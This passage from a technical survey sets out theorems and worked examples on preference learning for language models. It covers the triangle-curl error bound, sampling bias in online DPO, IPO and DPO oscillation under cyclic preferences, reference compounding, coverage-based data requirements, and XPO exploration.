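$$f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1)=0.$$

The triangle-curl, $\mathcal{I}$, is the average square of this sum over three responses drawn independently from the sampling distribution. Wills and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Preferences can depart from the model without forming a cycle. If annotators prefer A to B and B to C 80 per cent of the time each, the model implies that they prefer A to C 94 per cent of the time. If they instead prefer A to C 80 per cent of the time, the ranking is still consistent but the triangle-curl is positive.

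For a network trained on $n$ pairs, with its scores clipped to lie between $-B$ and $B$, the excess loss is at most

$$\underbrace{C\,(L_0N_0)^{-4s/d}}_{\text{limited capacity}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}}_{\text{no scores fit}} \;+\; \underbrace{8\,\mathfrak{R}_n + 2M\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}}_{\text{finite data}}$$

with probability $1-\alpha$. Here $L_0$ and $N_0$ set the network's depth and width, $s$ describes how smooth the ideal scores are, $d$ is the number of dimensions that describe a prompt and response, $C$ is a constant, and $M = \log(1+e^{2B})$. $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how well the class of networks can fit random labels on $n$ examples. A larger network reduces the capacity term but may increase $\mathfrak{R}_n$, and more data will not make up for a network that is too small.

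The circle of tastes, with its preferences of four in five, shows how the terms of the bound compare. Under uniform sampling its triangle-curl is 3.84, so the structural term is 0.160. The actual excess loss is 0.128 with the best possible scores, which are all equal. Neither more pairs nor a larger network reduces this loss. With scores clipped at 2 and 95 per cent confidence, the last term of the bound is 0.109 for 10,000 pairs and 0.011 for a million. Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, provided that the preference probabilities and the model's predictions stay away from 0 and 1.

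The runaway margin is a finite-data error, since enough repeated labels would reveal the minority view. The theorem does not cover margins that grow without bound, because clipping keeps them finite and the assumptions exclude preferences that are truly certain. The uncompared response is a finite-data problem only if the sampling distribution sometimes produces it. If it never does, more pairs from the same source will not help, and none of the three terms measures the problem, because each concerns pairs drawn from that distribution. Wills and colleagues warn that a policy can move every ratio in the preferred direction while both responses in a pair lose probability. For example, the C-heavy policy gets a perfect score on the comparison of A with B.

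## Mathematical results on sampling from the model and the bias it creates

Online DPO would expose the C-heavy policy from the earlier example, because C would appear in nearly every pair. But that policy produces C 99 per cent of the time and A 1 per cent, so about 98 pairs in 100 would compare C with itself and have no effect, and about 2 would compare C with A. B, with a probability of one in a hundred million, would almost certainly never appear.

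A policy that generates its own pairs therefore gets many judgements of what it already produces and few of anything else.

### Good responses that the policy rarely gives

Theorem 2 of Tan and colleagues concerns the gradient of the online DPO loss. The policy generates a group of outputs for a prompt, and a reward model ranks them. For a group of two, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \sum_{y_1,\,y_2}\bar\pi_\theta(y_1|x)\,\bar\pi_\theta(y_2|x)\;\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_r\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

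Here $p_r$ and $p_\theta$ are the reward model's and the policy's probabilities for the two possible orders. The bar marks probabilities that training treats as constants. The KL term is the same as in the offline theorem, except that the reward model's preferences replace the true ones.

The difference is the weight in front, the probability that the policy generates this particular group. Since the weight is a product of probabilities, it can't exceed the probability of either response. As a response's probability goes to zero, so does the contribution of every group that contains it, however high the response's reward. Groups without that response still contribute as usual, although Tan and colleagues write this limit as if the whole gradient vanished.

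Suppose a good response has a probability of 0.0001. The chance that it never appears in 2,000 draws is $0.9999^{2000}$, or about 82 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, we need about 30,000 draws, all for the same prompt. If it does appear, the pair containing it produces an update of ordinary size, so the weight in the theorem reflects how often such updates happen.

When every response has its own adjustable log-weight, sampling from the policy makes it learn rare responses more slowly. If annotators prefer a response to every alternative with probability $p$, and the policy generates it with probability $\pi$, the average push on its log-weight at the start of training is $2\beta\,\pi(1-\pi)(p-\tfrac12)$. If $p > \tfrac12$, the log-weight of a response with probability 0.1 therefore rises about 900 times as fast as that of an equally good response with probability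 0.0001.

Almost every individual response from a language model is rare. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. The total probability of a kind of response, such as all solutions that use a certain method, matters more in practice, because shared parameters let the policy generalise from one such response to another. If a kind of response has a probability of 0.0001 on every prompt, 2,000 draws on one prompt will probably miss it, but two draws on each of 50,000 prompts will produce about ten examples.

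Offline DPO also has this weighting. For pairs from any sampling distribution $\mu$, the weight is $\mu(y_1)\mu(y_2)$, so at the first step online DPO has the same weights as offline DPO on pairs from the starting model. Tan and colleagues make the same criticism of MoDiPO, an earlier preference method for text-to-motion models, whose fixed pairs come from a pretrained model. With online sampling the weights also change during training, because a good response appears more or less often as its probability rises or falls.

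A small weight slows learning but doesn't change DPO's minimum in the ideal case described earlier. In that case, more training and data can correct the bias for rare responses.

Tan and colleagues illustrate the problem with points on a plane. Their generator is a Gaussian centred at $(-2, 1)$ with a variance of 2 in each direction. The reward has two equally weighted peaks, at $(-3, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$. The generator's density is about 314 times higher at the nearer peak than at the farther one. They report that biased sampling limits online DPO in this test.

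*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier proofs by Foster and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues for an extreme case with two responses, where the starting policy is unlikely to give the better one even once. Any learner that starts from this policy, offline or online, may need exponentially more samples as the KL penalty weakens. Kim and colleagues prove that online DPO converges quickly if its batches are large enough to get past this early stage. Other methods add exploration bonuses for unlikely responses.

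### Comparing one good response with another

Tan and colleagues also argue that the two outputs in an online pair are too close in quality. Online DPO raises the probability of high-scoring outputs, so the outputs a policy produces often tend to score well, but the reward model must still rank one output in each pair below the other. They conclude that training treats roughly half of the high-preference outputs as unpreferred, and that the quality gap is smaller than in human-labelled data. The figure of one half is a heuristic that they do not derive.

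A simple model shows when it holds. Let $h$ be the share of the policy's outputs that count as good, draw two outputs independently, and let the annotator always choose the one with the higher score. A good output then loses only to a better one, which happens with an average probability of $h/2$:

| Share of outputs that are good | Good outputs labelled rejected |
|---|---|
| 90% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% |
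| 10% | 5% |

The estimate that half of the good outputs become the rejected member of a pair is accurate only when nearly every output is good. It is less accurate for methods that generate $K$ outputs and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest. If a fraction $h$ of outputs are good, these methods reject a fraction $h^{K-1}/K$ of the good ones, which is about 3 per cent when $K=4$ and $h=1/2$. MoDiPO selects its pairs this way, yet Tan and colleagues apply the same estimate to it.

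A label that rejects a good response in favour of a better one is also correct, and the good response will win its comparisons with worse ones. The problem is that labels for closely matched responses are noisy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 0.2 gives the better response a 55 per cent chance of winning, so 45 labels in 100 are wrong. Establishing the order at two standard errors takes about 400 labels, compared with about 10 for a gap of 2. At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so a wrong label moves the policy as much as a correct one.

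Whether the score gap between two samples shrinks as the policy improves depends on how scores are distributed under the reference policy. If they follow a normal distribution, moving to the optimal policy raises their average but doesn't change their spread, so the typical gap stays the same. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the average gap falls from 0.33 to 0.10, because most samples from the optimal policy score close to the maximum. The second case is probably more realistic, because with $\beta = 0.1$ and a standard deviation of 1, the normal distribution would require responses ten standard deviations better than average, which a language model is unlikely to produce. The argument about small gaps is therefore plausible late in training but weaker at the start, when the policy still gives many poor responses.

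Tan and colleagues also see a benefit in online sampling. It supplies varied unpreferred outputs that change with the policy, so the model learns to avoid more than the few bad examples in a fixed dataset.

### How the choice of opponents changes the optimum

Sampling can also change the policy that training aims for, even with unlimited labels. Chen and colleagues study this mainly for IPO, because its optimum has a closed form. If $w_\mu(y)$ is the win rate of $y$ against opponents drawn from $\mu$, the optimum is

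$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w_\mu(y)/\beta}, \qquad w_\mu(y) = \sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,P(y \succ y').$$

In the formulas here, $\beta$ is the penalty strength, whereas Chen and colleagues use it for the inverse of the penalty strength. The sampling distribution has an effect only through the opponents, but that effect can be large.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses. Two are good, with Bradley-Terry scores of 1 and 0, and the other 998 have scores of $-5$. Under uniform sampling, the good responses are nearly always compared with poor ones, which both beat more than 99 per cent of the time, so their win rates differ by less than half a percentage point. At $\beta = 0.1$ and with a uniform reference, IPO then makes the better response only 1.05 times as probable as the other. If nearly all samples are one of the two good responses, their win rates differ by 23 percentage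 points and the better response becomes 10 times as probable as the other.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version for what they call strongly transitive preferences, which follow one consistent order and do not weaken as two responses get further apart in it. For such preferences, IPO ranks the responses correctly under any sampling distribution. Shifting sampling towards higher-ranked responses widens the gap between two of them if the better one's extra win rate is concentrated against strong opponents, meaning that, for every $m$, its average over the top $m$ opponents is at least its average over all opponents. They show that this condition holds among the good responses when there are a few clearly separated ones and a long tail of poor ones.

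The condition can fail for other pairs. Take three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and let $\beta = 0.1$. If the sampling probabilities change from uniform to 80, 15 and 5 per cent, the policy's margin between the top two responses rises from 2.04 to 2.27, while its margin between the bottom two falls from 2.04 to 1.66.

The sampling distribution makes no such difference to DPO in the example with 1,000 responses, because the preferences there follow the Bradley-Terry model. DPO makes the better of the two good responses 22,026 times as probable as the other under either distribution. For preferences that do not follow the model, Chen and colleagues prove a weaker result, that a small shift towards more even sampling, or towards the lowest-scoring response, reduces a weighted average of the gaps. The proof drops terms that are negligible only when the scores are far apart. Those terms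 do not shrink with the size of the shift, so for very small shifts the bound does not show whether the average rises or falls.

Sampling more of the good responses can also correct a ranking. Suppose annotators prefer A to B and A to C 55 per cent of the time each, and prefer B to C 95 per cent of the time. Under uniform sampling, A's win rate is 53 per cent and B's is 63 per cent, so IPO ranks B first even though A beats both alternatives. B leads because it beats C so often. If 90 per cent of the samples are A and the rest are split evenly between B and C, A's win rate is 50.5 per cent and B's is 47.8 per cent, so A ranks first.

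Chen and colleagues prove that if one response beats every other in direct comparison, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank it first, but no single distribution does this for all preferences. At the minimum of DPO's loss, the predicted average win rates match the actual ones, and a response's predicted win rate rises with its implicit reward. DPO therefore ranks responses by implicit reward in the same order as IPO for a given sampling distribution, so the result also holds for DPO. In this example, a policy that gives C less often also produces better data.

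### Repeated rounds when preferences form a cycle

Chen and colleagues describe training in repeated rounds with two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $\alpha$, is how far the reference follows the current policy. The second, $\lambda$, is the share of responses that come from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source $\pi_0$:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0.$$

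Each IPO round then produces

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)}(y)\,e^{w_t(y)/\beta},$$

where $w_t$ is the win rate against $\mu_t$. With $\alpha = 0$ the reference never changes, and with $\alpha = 1$ each policy becomes the reference for the next round. With $\lambda = 1$ all responses are on-policy. The model assumes that every round has unlimited labels and trains all the way to its optimum.

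Cyclic preferences show how such rounds can fail to settle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, and let both the original reference and $\pi_0$ be uniform. By symmetry, the policy then stays uniform. But if the policy favours A, then A is the most common opponent in the next round. C beats A, so the next policy favours C. B beats C, so the policy after that favours B, and the cycle continues.

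For this cycle, Chen and colleagues' results give a condition for convergence from any starting policy and a condition for oscillation near the uniform one:

$$\text{convergence: } \alpha + \frac{\sqrt3\,a}{2}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\beta} < 1, \qquad\qquad \text{oscillation: } \alpha^2 + \frac{a^2}{3}\cdot\frac{\lambda^2}{\beta^2} > 1.$$

Suppose $a = 0.4$, so that the preferred response in each comparison wins nine times out of ten, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The rounds must converge when $\lambda/\beta$ is below about 1.44, and they oscillate near the uniform policy when it is above 3.75. Between these values, the uniform policy recovers from small disturbances, but the theorems do not rule out oscillation when the starting policy is far from uniform. At $\beta = 0.1$, convergence is guaranteed for on-policy shares up to 14 per cent, and oscillation begins at 37.5 per cent. If $\alpha = 1$, any on-policy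 share above zero makes the uniform policy unstable.

The convergence condition extends to any preferences when a measure of how far they depart from 50-50 replaces $\sqrt3\,a$. It becomes very strict when there are many responses. For 1,000 responses with no special structure, a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the worst-case version allows an on-policy share of only 0.04 per cent. Chen and colleagues call the condition conservative, and failing to meet it doesn't mean training will oscillate.

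They prove that DPO can oscillate as well, with $16a^2/3$ in place of $a^2/3$. In the same example, the threshold for $\lambda/\beta$ falls from 3.75 to about 0.94. The thresholds differ by a factor of four because the sigmoid's slope at zero is one quarter, so DPO has to change its scores by four times as much to match a small change in win rate. A convergence theorem for DPO also exists, but it assumes that the scores stay bounded, and in this example it covers values of $\lambda/\beta$ only up to about 0.014 at best. The wide gap between 0.014 and 0.94 is due more to a loose bound than to anything known about DPO's behaviour.

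The instability results depend heavily on the assumption that each round trains the policy all the way to that round's optimum. The online DPO loop described earlier takes only one gradient step before drawing new responses. With a fixed reference, fully on-policy sampling, $a = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, complete rounds make the policy oscillate under both IPO and DPO. Near the uniform policy, smaller steps prevent this overshooting, and the policy returns to uniform if each round covers less than about 32 per cent of the distance to its optimum for IPO, or 2.3 per cent for DPO. The instability results therefore apply most directly to iterative training, in which developers collect a large batch, train on it fully and start again.

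### Repeated rounds when preferences have a consistent order

Even when preferences contain no cycles, the policy can concentrate on a single response. Chen and colleagues prove this for IPO when preferences are strongly transitive and each response does strictly better than the one ranked below it against at least one opponent. If $\alpha = 1$, the probability of the top response goes to one. The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are, eventually falls every round and approaches zero.

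If $\alpha < 1$, every response keeps some probability. With a uniform reference, the top response's share eventually satisfies

$$\pi_t(\text{top}) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{1}{e^{\lambda\delta/(2\beta(1-\alpha))} - 1},$$

where $\delta$ is $1-\lambda$ times the smallest difference in win rate between neighbours in the ranking, measured against $\pi_0$. For the three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, take a uniform $\pi_0$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. With $\alpha = 0.9$ the bound guarantees the top response at least 91.5 per cent of the probability. With a fixed reference the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

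Because of an error in its proof, the bound suggests that concentration depends on the on-policy share $\lambda$. The proof multiplies the change in each round by $\lambda/\beta$, but the definition of the dynamics gives $1/\beta$. With the correct factor, a policy that becomes its own reference collapses even when $\lambda = 0$ and every response comes from a fixed source.

A short calculation shows what the policy approaches. Where the rounds settle, $\pi_{t+1}$ equals $\pi_t$, and collecting the terms gives

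$$\log\pi(y) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{w(y)}{\beta(1-\alpha)} + \text{constant}.$$

In the long run, a reference that partly follows the policy has the same effect as a fixed reference with penalty strength $\beta(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the effective penalty strength is one tenth of what the developer set.

In the same formula, the original reference keeps its full weight in the final policy when $\alpha < 1$. The preference term grows and may overwhelm it, but a response that the reference strongly favours still has an advantage. This qualifies Chen and colleagues' broader argument that a more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent concentration because its influence fades over the rounds.

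### Why replacing the reference compounds the reward

Kim and colleagues identify the same problem in REBEL, a method by Gao and colleagues (2024) that trains the policy to match differences between a reward model's scores. REBEL uses the previous round's policy as the reference. If each round reaches its optimum, the first multiplies the starting probabilities $\pi_0$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, the second multiplies the result by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, and after $K$ rounds

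$$\pi_K(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{K r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum of a single round with penalty strength $\beta/K$. As the rounds continue, the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward.

Suppose two responses start with equal probability, their scores differ by 0.1, and $\beta = 0.1$. Annotators prefer the higher-scoring one only 52.5 per cent of the time. The policy produces that response 73 per cent of the time after one round, which is the optimum under the original objective, and 99.995 per cent of the time after ten rounds. With the starting model as the reference, the policy's implicit reward after ten rounds predicts that annotators prefer this response 73 per cent of the time.

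Kim and colleagues therefore advise against using the previous policy as the reference in online DPO. One remedy is to keep the starting model as the reference throughout. The other is to let the reference move but subtract the reward that the policy has already absorbed, by training each round on

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

If training can match these values exactly, both remedies lead to the same policy. In practice, Kim and colleagues use an adjustable coefficient for the subtracted term.

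Compounding is harmful only if the developer wanted the policy that the original $\beta$ defines. Ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ with a moving reference produce the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.1$, and a developer may prefer to get there gradually. But how far the policy moves then depends as much on the number of rounds as on $\beta$.

### Simulations with HelpSteer ratings

Chen and colleagues ran their IPO dynamics on preferences derived from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of 35,331 responses with ratings for several qualities. They took four responses to a prompt, chose one quality at random for each pair, and used the sigmoid function to turn the difference in ratings into a preference probability. Because different pairs could use different qualities, the resulting preferences sometimes contained cycles. After filtering, they had 118 cyclic instances and 4,924 strongly transitive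 ones.

Each simulation started from a uniform policy and ran for 3,000 rounds. In one cyclic instance, the policy converged when both $\alpha$ and $\lambda/\beta$ were small. It oscillated at $\alpha = 0.9$ with $\lambda/\beta = 0.4$, and at $\alpha = 0.45$ with $\lambda/\beta = 8$. Across the cyclic instances, the average size of the oscillations grew as either quantity increased, although the instances differed widely at high values. In the ordered instances, raising either quantity brought the final entropy close to zero.

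The simulations show that the theorems' predictions are not limited to specially constructed matrices. They are weaker evidence of how often real training would oscillate, because each one repeatedly applies the update formula to four responses without training a language model. The cycles come from switching between qualities, so counting them doesn't show how often a person's overall preferences are circular. The results also treat $\lambda/\beta$ as a single quantity, although in the definition $\beta$ scales the effect of off-policy opponents as well.

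### Separating the causes of concentration

A policy can become concentrated without any bias in sampling, because the optimal policy is itself concentrated when $\beta$ is small. Measuring the effect of sampling therefore requires changing only the source of the responses while holding the penalty and the reference rule fixed.

The three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0 allow such a comparison. The table gives the top response's eventual probability under the idealised dynamics, with a uniform original reference and $\beta = 0.5$:

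| Reference rule | IPO, uniform sampling | IPO, fully on-policy | DPO, either kind of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ($\alpha = 0$) | 47.5% | 47.7% | 86.7% |
| Mostly follows the policy ($\alpha = 0.9$) | 98.3% | 99.0% | over 99.99% |
| Replaced each round ($\alpha = 1$) | approaches 100% | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |

Under IPO, on-policy sampling adds less than one percentage point to the top response's share, whereas the moving reference roughly doubles it. The DPO figures are the same for both kinds of sampling because these preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. IPO's figures are lower at the same $\beta$ because win rates differ less than scores do.

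Sampling has a larger effect on IPO when most possible responses are poor, as in the example with 1,000 responses. The example also shows why greater concentration is hard to classify as good or bad. Stronger opponents let IPO distinguish the better of two good responses, but the policy then gives the other one less often.

For DPO with a fixed reference and Bradley-Terry preferences, on-policy sampling can make the policy more concentrated only when training is incomplete or data is limited, for instance when the policy never generates a rare good response. Training experiments often report a loss of diversity, but a run that also refreshes its reference or uses a small $\beta$ should lose diversity even with responses from a fixed and varied source.

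## Theorems comparing how much data each method needs

The theorems that compare offline and online preference learning reach different conclusions, but they are consistent because they rest on different assumptions and do not all define an online method the same way. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline and online learning give the same policy, and Shi, Zhou and Du find that plain offline and plain on-policy DPO converge at the same kind of rate. Song and colleagues prove that offline methods need much wider coverage, and Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy DPO needs far fewer comparisons. We can explain the differences most simply by starting with the case where the methods perform equally well and then changing one assumption at a time.

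### The case in which the methods tie

Swamy and colleagues compare two uses of one fixed set of preference pairs. The offline method runs DPO on the pairs. The online method fits a reward model to them, samples new responses from the policy, and trains the policy on the reward model's judgements. The proof that both lead to the same policy has three steps:

1. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores $\hat r$ that make the observed labels most likely.
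2. The best policy for those scores is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$. By assumption, the policy class contains this policy and training finds it.
3. The implicit reward of this policy equals $\hat r$, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt and cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. The policy's DPO loss therefore equals the reward model's loss. A policy with a lower DPO loss would define scores that fit the labels better than $\hat r$ does. The reward model could have expressed those scores too, so no such policy exists.

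In a later version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues state the result for whole sets of solutions, which matters when the data do not determine a single best policy. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, a reward model fitted to the single comparison can give C a high score, just as DPO can give it a high probability.

Sampling cannot resolve this question, because labels from a reward model fitted to the old pairs add no information about people's preferences. In principle, one could compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling.

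### Coverage when all the labels are old

Song and colleagues study the same kind of online method, which fits a reward model to fixed pairs and then applies reinforcement learning. This is not online DPO, because no annotator compares the new responses. They still find a difference, because they drop the assumption that the reward model and the policy can express the same scores. Their reward model's scores lie between $-b$ and $b$, which developers can enforce by clipping, whereas DPO's implicit rewards have no limit.

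The limit on the scores also limits how far the policy can move. The reference policy has an average score of at least $-b$ and pays no KL penalty. The trained policy has an average score of at most $b$, and it must do at least as well as the reference after paying its penalty. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2b}{\beta}.$$

Coverage enters because training makes the scores accurate on average over the reference policy's responses, while performance depends on their accuracy over the trained policy's responses. If the trained policy gives a response 1,000 times as often as the reference does, an error in that response's score counts 1,000 times as much. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned scores on the reference policy's responses. Song and colleagues bound the loss of performance, measured by the RLHF objective with the true rewards,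 as follows:

$$\text{offline DPO: } O\big(C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad\qquad \text{online reinforcement learning: } O\big(C_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

Here $C_{\text{all}}$ is the largest ratio $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over all policies and responses. $C_{\text{near}}$ is the largest such ratio among policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $2b/\beta$, so it is never larger than $C_{\text{all}}$.

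They also use a version of the three-response example described earlier to prove that offline methods need the wider condition. $C_{\text{all}}$ is finite for a language model that gives every response a nonzero probability. But with $10^{470}$ possible strings, the least likely one has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$, so $C_{\text{all}}$ is at least $10^{470}$. The offline bound then guarantees nothing, although this does not prove that offline DPO will fail.

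Partial coverage can be a demanding condition too. With scores between $-1$ and $1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20. A policy within that limit can give probability one half to a response that the reference produces once in $10^{18}$ draws. Song and colleagues point out this exponential growth, and their theorem is useful only if $C_{\text{near}}$ is reasonably small.

The advantage in this theorem comes from bounded scores and from a KL penalty measured on the policy's own responses. Song and colleagues show that DPO would have the same guarantee if we first removed every policy whose KL divergence exceeds $2b/\beta$. Nobody can do this filtering exactly, but their method HyPO approximates it by adding to the DPO loss a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled responses.

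Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, reach a more favourable result for offline methods. They require the data to cover the best policy well, but not every other policy. However, they also assume that the policy class contains a policy that is optimal for every possible pair, and that every log-probability is bounded in size. This bound excludes the policies with zero or unbounded probability ratios that cause the failure in Song and colleagues' proof.

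The result depends heavily on the limit on log-probabilities. Suppose the best policy and the dataset both give two responses about half of the time each and a third response once in a billion draws. The data then cover the best policy perfectly. Now suppose a learned policy gives the third response 99 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly between the first two. It has the right ratio between those two, and its average squared score error on the data is below one millionth because the third response almost never appears in the data. Only a tight limit on log-probabilities or an extremely small training error would exclude this policy. For strings of 100 tokens the limit cannot be tight, since some log-probabilities must be below $-1{,}080$.

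### New labels and coverage that improves

Kim and colleagues analyse online DPO itself and change the source of the labels. An annotator with the true preferences now labels every new batch, so sampling does bring in new information. The policies have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)},$$

where $\phi$ describes a prompt and response by $d$ known features, and $\theta$ holds their weights. The weights of the target policy, $\theta^*$, lie within a distance $R$ of zero, where training starts.

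Coverage here refers to features instead of individual responses. If the sampled responses hardly vary in some feature, comparing them reveals little about its weight. The coverage coefficient is the smallest number $C$ for which the target policy's responses vary at most $C$ times as much as the sampled ones in every direction of the feature space, so a large $C$ means poor coverage. Kim and colleagues write $C(r)$ for the largest value of this coefficient among all policies within a distance $r$ of the target.

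For offline learning, they prove a lower bound that applies to every method. With $n$ pairs from the starting model, no method can guarantee an error in $\theta$ much smaller than $\sqrt{C(R)/n}$. For on-policy DPO, which trains on a new batch from the current policy in each round, they prove an upper bound. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, the total numbers of comparisons are roughly

$$\text{offline: at least } \frac{C(R)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad\qquad \text{on-policy: } \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C(R)\log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right).$$

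With a coverage coefficient of 1,000, an error of 0.1 and a radius of 5, offline learning needs on the order of 100,000 comparisons and on-policy DPO needs about 4,000, ignoring constants and any further logarithmic factors. The on-policy figure comes from the coverage term, which is about 3,900 and larger than $R^2/\epsilon^2$, which is 2,500. An error of 0.1 in the weights means the KL divergence from the target policy is at most 0.01.

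In offline learning, coverage stays fixed as the required precision increases, so the factor of $1/\epsilon^2$ multiplies the 1,000. On-policy training needs less data because poor coverage raises its data requirement mostly in the early rounds. By the time it needs high precision, its samples already cover the target well.

Each round works as follows. The first batch gives a rough estimate of $\theta^*$, and the new policy lies closer to the target than the old one did. Every policy in this smaller region covers the target better, so the next batch contains more informative pairs. If $\beta$ is about $1/R$, and again without constants and logarithms, the bound on the distance after a round is

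$$r_{\text{new}} = R\,\sqrt{\frac{C(r_{\text{old}})}{n}}.$$

Suppose coverage worsens exponentially with distance, from 1 at the target to 1,000 at a distance of 5, and each round uses 5,000 comparisons:

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 22 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 0.09 |

The three rounds use 15,000 comparisons. If the coefficient stayed at 1,000, reaching this distance would take about 3 million comparisons by the same formula. Both totals are higher than the earlier figures, which omit more factors. The earlier figure for offline learning also comes from a lower bound.

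The second and third rounds can use smaller batches because coverage has already improved. Kim and colleagues prove that when the coefficient falls fast enough, a developer can start with a large batch, use smaller ones in between, and finish with another large batch for precision. The total amount of data is then on the order of the first and last batches combined.

These numbers illustrate how the requirements scale and shouldn't guide the size of a real dataset. With ten features and $\beta = 1/R$, the explicit constants in the on-policy theorem already multiply to more than 280,000. The theorem also assumes the features are fixed and known, whereas real language models learn them during training.

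The comparison with offline learning assumes that the offline pairs come from the starting model. If another model wrote responses with a coverage coefficient of 10, the lower bound in the example would fall from 100,000 to 1,000 comparisons. With a fixed dataset this good, the theorem would no longer show that on-policy DPO needs less data.

Kim and colleagues also assume that the annotator's preferences are exact. If the labels come from a reward model fitted to the old pairs, the policy converges quickly towards that model's preferences rather than the annotator's.

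### Good responses that the starting model almost never gives

Both methods need a first batch about as large as the coverage coefficient. With a coefficient of one billion and the other numbers unchanged, on-policy DPO needs about 4 billion comparisons and offline learning needs 100 billion. Even on-policy sampling therefore needs a very large amount of data when the model almost never produces good responses.

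Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, put a number on this limitation in the two-response case mentioned earlier, where the reference policy rarely gives the better response. Online DPO draws one pair per round and refits the policy to all the pairs so far. With constant probability, every policy it produces remains clearly worse than the best one for at least

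$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. A smaller $\beta$ makes the problem harder because the best policy can then strongly favour a response that the reference almost never gives. The bound amounts to about 6 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. The theorem does not cover the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$, since it requires $\beta$ to be below about 0.087.

Their remedy, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), makes two changes to online DPO. Each pair contains one response $y$ from the current policy and one response $\tilde y$ from the reference policy. XPO also adds the following term to the loss that training minimises, with a coefficient $\alpha$ that sets its strength:

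$$\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i|x_i).$$

The extra term rewards the policy for giving the reference's responses less often, which shifts probability to other responses. The DPO part of the loss penalizes this shift only where it conflicts with existing labels, so the policy tries responses that the data have not yet ruled out. In reinforcement learning theory, this principle is called optimism, which means treating untested options as if they were as good as the evidence allows. Trying these responses either finds an improvement or leads to new labels that show they are bad.

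In the example with A, B and C, ordinary DPO does not distinguish between the A-heavy and C-heavy policies. XPO favours the C-heavy one, which almost always gives C, the response that nobody has compared. XPO then tests that choice quickly because it draws one response in each pair from the reference policy. About 79 pairs in 100 therefore compare C with A or B, instead of about 2 in 100 under ordinary online DPO.

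XPO's guarantee replaces coverage by the starting model with a quantity called coverability. This is the coverage coefficient of the best possible sampling distribution for the policy class, which nobody needs to know or sample from. With two responses it is at most 2, however rarely the reference gives the better one, because sampling both equally often would be enough. For an error of $\epsilon$ in the RLHF objective and a class of $|\Pi|$ policies, the number of comparisons is on the order of

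$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the ranges of the rewards and the implicit rewards. The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ no longer appears.

A class that contained every possible policy over strings of 100 tokens would have a coverability of $10^{470}$. XPO helps when the policies in the class are similar enough for a single distribution to cover them all. Each round also requires minimising a loss that is generally non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect this to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks. In their preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of online DPO with significantly less preference data.

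Up to a constant, XPO's term is the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ with a minus sign. To counter offline overfitting, Fisch and colleagues add the same divergence with a plus sign, which keeps the policy near responses that the reference gives. In *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) derive both versions from one objective. Offline, their term raises the probability of the chosen responses in the data, because no later label can correct a mistaken guess about an untested response. Online, it lowers the probability of the reference's responses, because training then collects comparisons that correct mistaken guesses.

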